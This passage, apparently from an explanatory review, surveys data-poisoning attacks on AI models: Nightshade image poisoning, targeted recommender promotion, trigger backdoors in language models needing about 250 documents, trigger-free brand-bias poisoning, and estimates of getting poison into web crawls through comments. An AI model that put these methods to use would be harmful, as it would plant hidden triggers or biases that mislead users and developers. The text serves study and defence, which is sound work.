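D( F(x + δ), F(xᵃ) ), with δ too small for people to notice.

Here F is the part of an image model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, rather than a filter function, and D is the distance between two such lists. The altered photograph still looks like a dog, and its caption is correct, but to the model it resembles a cat. Each poison image has more effect than a clean one because the poison images all push training in the same direction, while ordinary images of dogs vary widely. About 50 poison images gave a success rate of 70% to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84%.

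Poison for "fantasy art" also affected prompts for "dragon" and for the fantasy artist Michael Whelan. If the filter function covers only prompts that contain "fantasy art", this spread is collateral damage. But it helps the attacker, because users can't avoid the poison by choosing a synonym. Whether the attacker wants the spread depends on which prompts they include in the concept, and someone who wanted to ruin "dragon" but spare "fantasy art" might find it hard.

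Many narrow attacks can add up to an availability attack. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in one model, it could no longer produce meaningful images for any prompt, including prompts about concepts they had not poisoned. They propose the attack, Nightshade, as a deterrent that artists and publishers could use against companies that train on their work without permission, so the "attacker" may be the owner of the data.

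### Some of a recommender's users

In a recommender system, the natural group is a set of users. *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who wants to promote a product, such as a dietary supplement, to older people only. The attacker doesn't know anyone's age, so the filter function uses behaviour, returning 1 for users who have interacted with every item on a list of products such as medications and walking canes.

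This attack targets federated recommenders, in which users' devices train a shared model without uploading their histories. The model represents each user and each item as an embedding and recommends items that suit the user's embedding. The attacker controls a few fake users and can read the shared item embeddings but not the embeddings of real users. The attacker therefore invents two sets of user embeddings, one resembling the target group, who bought the listed items, and one resembling everyone else, and pushes the two sets apart. As in the green-car attack, the fake users then send altered model updates rather than false data. These updates move the promoted item's embedding towards the target group and away from the others.

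The table shows what share of users saw the promoted item among their top recommendations. Fake users made up 0.1% or 0.2% of the total.

| Dataset | Target group, top 5 | Other users, top 5 | Target group, top 10 | Other users, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K (films) | 100% | 6.3% | 100% | 38.4% |
| MovieLens-1M (films) | 100% | 3.8% | 100% | 12.3% |
| Steam (games) | 100% | 6.3% | 100% | 57.7% |

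On MovieLens-1M, the attack by Yan, Qiao and colleagues reached the whole target group and was much more selective than earlier attacks that did the same. Those earlier attacks also put the promoted item in the top five for 32% to 100% of other users. The new attack hardly changed the overall quality of recommendations.

Still, most of the people who saw the promoted item may not have been its targets. The percentages for rival attacks on the Steam data are consistent with a target group of 61 users. If the group was that size, 6.3% of the remaining users is about 230 people, nearly four times the target group, and 57.7% is more than 2,000. Promoting something to a small group without anyone else noticing is therefore harder than it looks from the percentages.

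A server can resist the attack by taking the median of users' updates instead of the average, since a few fake users rarely determine a median. This weakened the attack on the two film datasets, but the defence made recommendations worse and stopped working once fake users reached about 1%. Another defence, Bulyan, sometimes made the attack stronger.

### Does the number of poison documents grow with the model?

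Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a fixed number of poison documents can be enough to attack a language model during pretraining. Researchers had long described such attacks by the share of data that the attacker controls. If an attack needed a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poison document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger.

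The attack failed with 100 poison documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poison examples also mattered more than their share when the attacker made a model switch from English to German, or poisoned its fine-tuning data so it would comply with harmful requests.

All of these attacks rely on a trigger, so the result doesn't show how many documents it takes to poison a topic. A trigger phrase is normally absent from clean data, so adding more clean text doesn't teach the model what should follow it. But more web text usually means more true statements about a topic. In the terms used for classifiers, g grows with the dataset, so if the attack needs a certain α, the number of poison documents has to grow too.

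Nightshade fits this argument. When Shan and colleagues added clean images related to the attacked concept, the number of poison images needed for 90% success rose proportionally, averaging about 2% of the number of related clean images.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests the opposite for language models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues poisoned pretraining data with short texts that favour Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna, without using a trigger. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to new statements that favour the attacker's choice. A clean model did so 52% to 55% of the time.

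They set the poison as a share of the data, but the results can also be compared by amount of poison because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The table pairs models that saw similar amounts of poison, although the larger model in each pair trained on roughly ten times as much clean text.

| Poison tokens (approx.) | Smaller model | Rise in preference (points) | Larger model | Rise in preference (points) |
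|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 65 million parameters | 9.5 | 709 million parameters | 11.1 |
| 560,000 | 150 million | 16.0 | 1.3 billion | 11.2 |
| 2.7 million | 65 million | 18.6 | 709 million | 17.6 |
| 5.6 million | 150 million | 20.1 | 1.3 billion | 18.7 |

Three of the four pairs show nearly the same effect, so here too the amount of poison seems to matter more than its share of the training data. One possible reason is that ordinary web text rarely compares Citroën and Renault on rough roads, so the clean data contain plenty about both companies but little that contradicts the poison. By contrast, every ordinary picture of a dog contradicts the claim that dogs look like cats. If this is right, the amount of poison an attacker needs depends less on how much clean text covers the topic than on how much of it contradicts the particular claim. But larger models may also learn more from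 each example, which would offset the extra clean data, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

The effect also shrank when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. With 0.1% poison, it fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. Someone using the finished chatbot might barely notice the bias. In the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, however, such a bias survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

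Triggered attacks don't always survive the later stages of training either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a 2026 study of models that act as agents, poisoning 0.01% of the data or less left a trigger that worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after those stages. Even for the smallest model, 0.01% was about 1.5 million tokens, over three times as many as in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. Those 250 documents were therefore enough for one easily learned behaviour, but the number doesn't hold for backdoors in general.

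Model size has no consistent effect on topic attacks during fine-tuning. When Yan, Yadav and colleagues tested models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, slanting answers against a topic worked about as well on the larger model, but inserting the line of code worked less well. For poison meant to degrade a language model on everything, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that vulnerability changes during training, so comparing a small model with a large one at different stages can misrepresent the effect of size.

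### From the open web into a model

These experiments put the poison directly into the training data. An outsider has to get it there, and Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for someone who posts comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those also survived filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

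0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

That is a small share of the web, but about twice Wikipedia's share of a modern training set. To get 250 poisoned documents into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who could identify the ones that do in advance would need only about 6,300 comments.

Poisoning a topic would probably take far more poison. In the brand experiments, around 520,000 tokens of poison raised the largest model's preference by 11 points before fine-tuning. Comments of the length Graf and colleagues used contain about 50 tokens each, so the attacker would need to post roughly 270,000 of them. An automated campaign might manage that, but websites would have many chances to notice. Graf and colleagues didn't post on real sites and tested only one set of filters, so all of these numbers are rough.

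Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, and topic poison survives this better than triggers do. In tests, rewriting removed the poison from attacks based on gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the false claims about brands survived because a faithful rewrite keeps their meaning.

People have tried to influence what automated systems return on a single topic, as when extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens to corrupt an image search. Showing that such a campaign worked through training is much harder. Many assistants also search the web when a user asks a question, so a false page can affect the answer without being in the training data. In November 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading websites. Tian and Rizoiu point out that this was a failure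 in choosing sources, not in training. They also do not suggest that any chatbot in use had learned from the bushfire posts.

A network of propaganda sites could affect a chatbot through both its training data and its search results, since the same articles can end up in each. If a false answer comes from live search, blocking the sites should stop it immediately, but a model that learned the falsehood in training will keep repeating it after the sites have gone. A simple way to tell the two apart is to ask the same questions with web search switched off. A false answer that persists must come from the model itself, though the model may have learned it from ordinary misinformation that wasn't written for machines. A correct answer is weaker evidence that the falsehood came from search, because some of the models that Tian and Rizoiu poisoned named the right capital when asked directly and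 still made wrong choices in the game.
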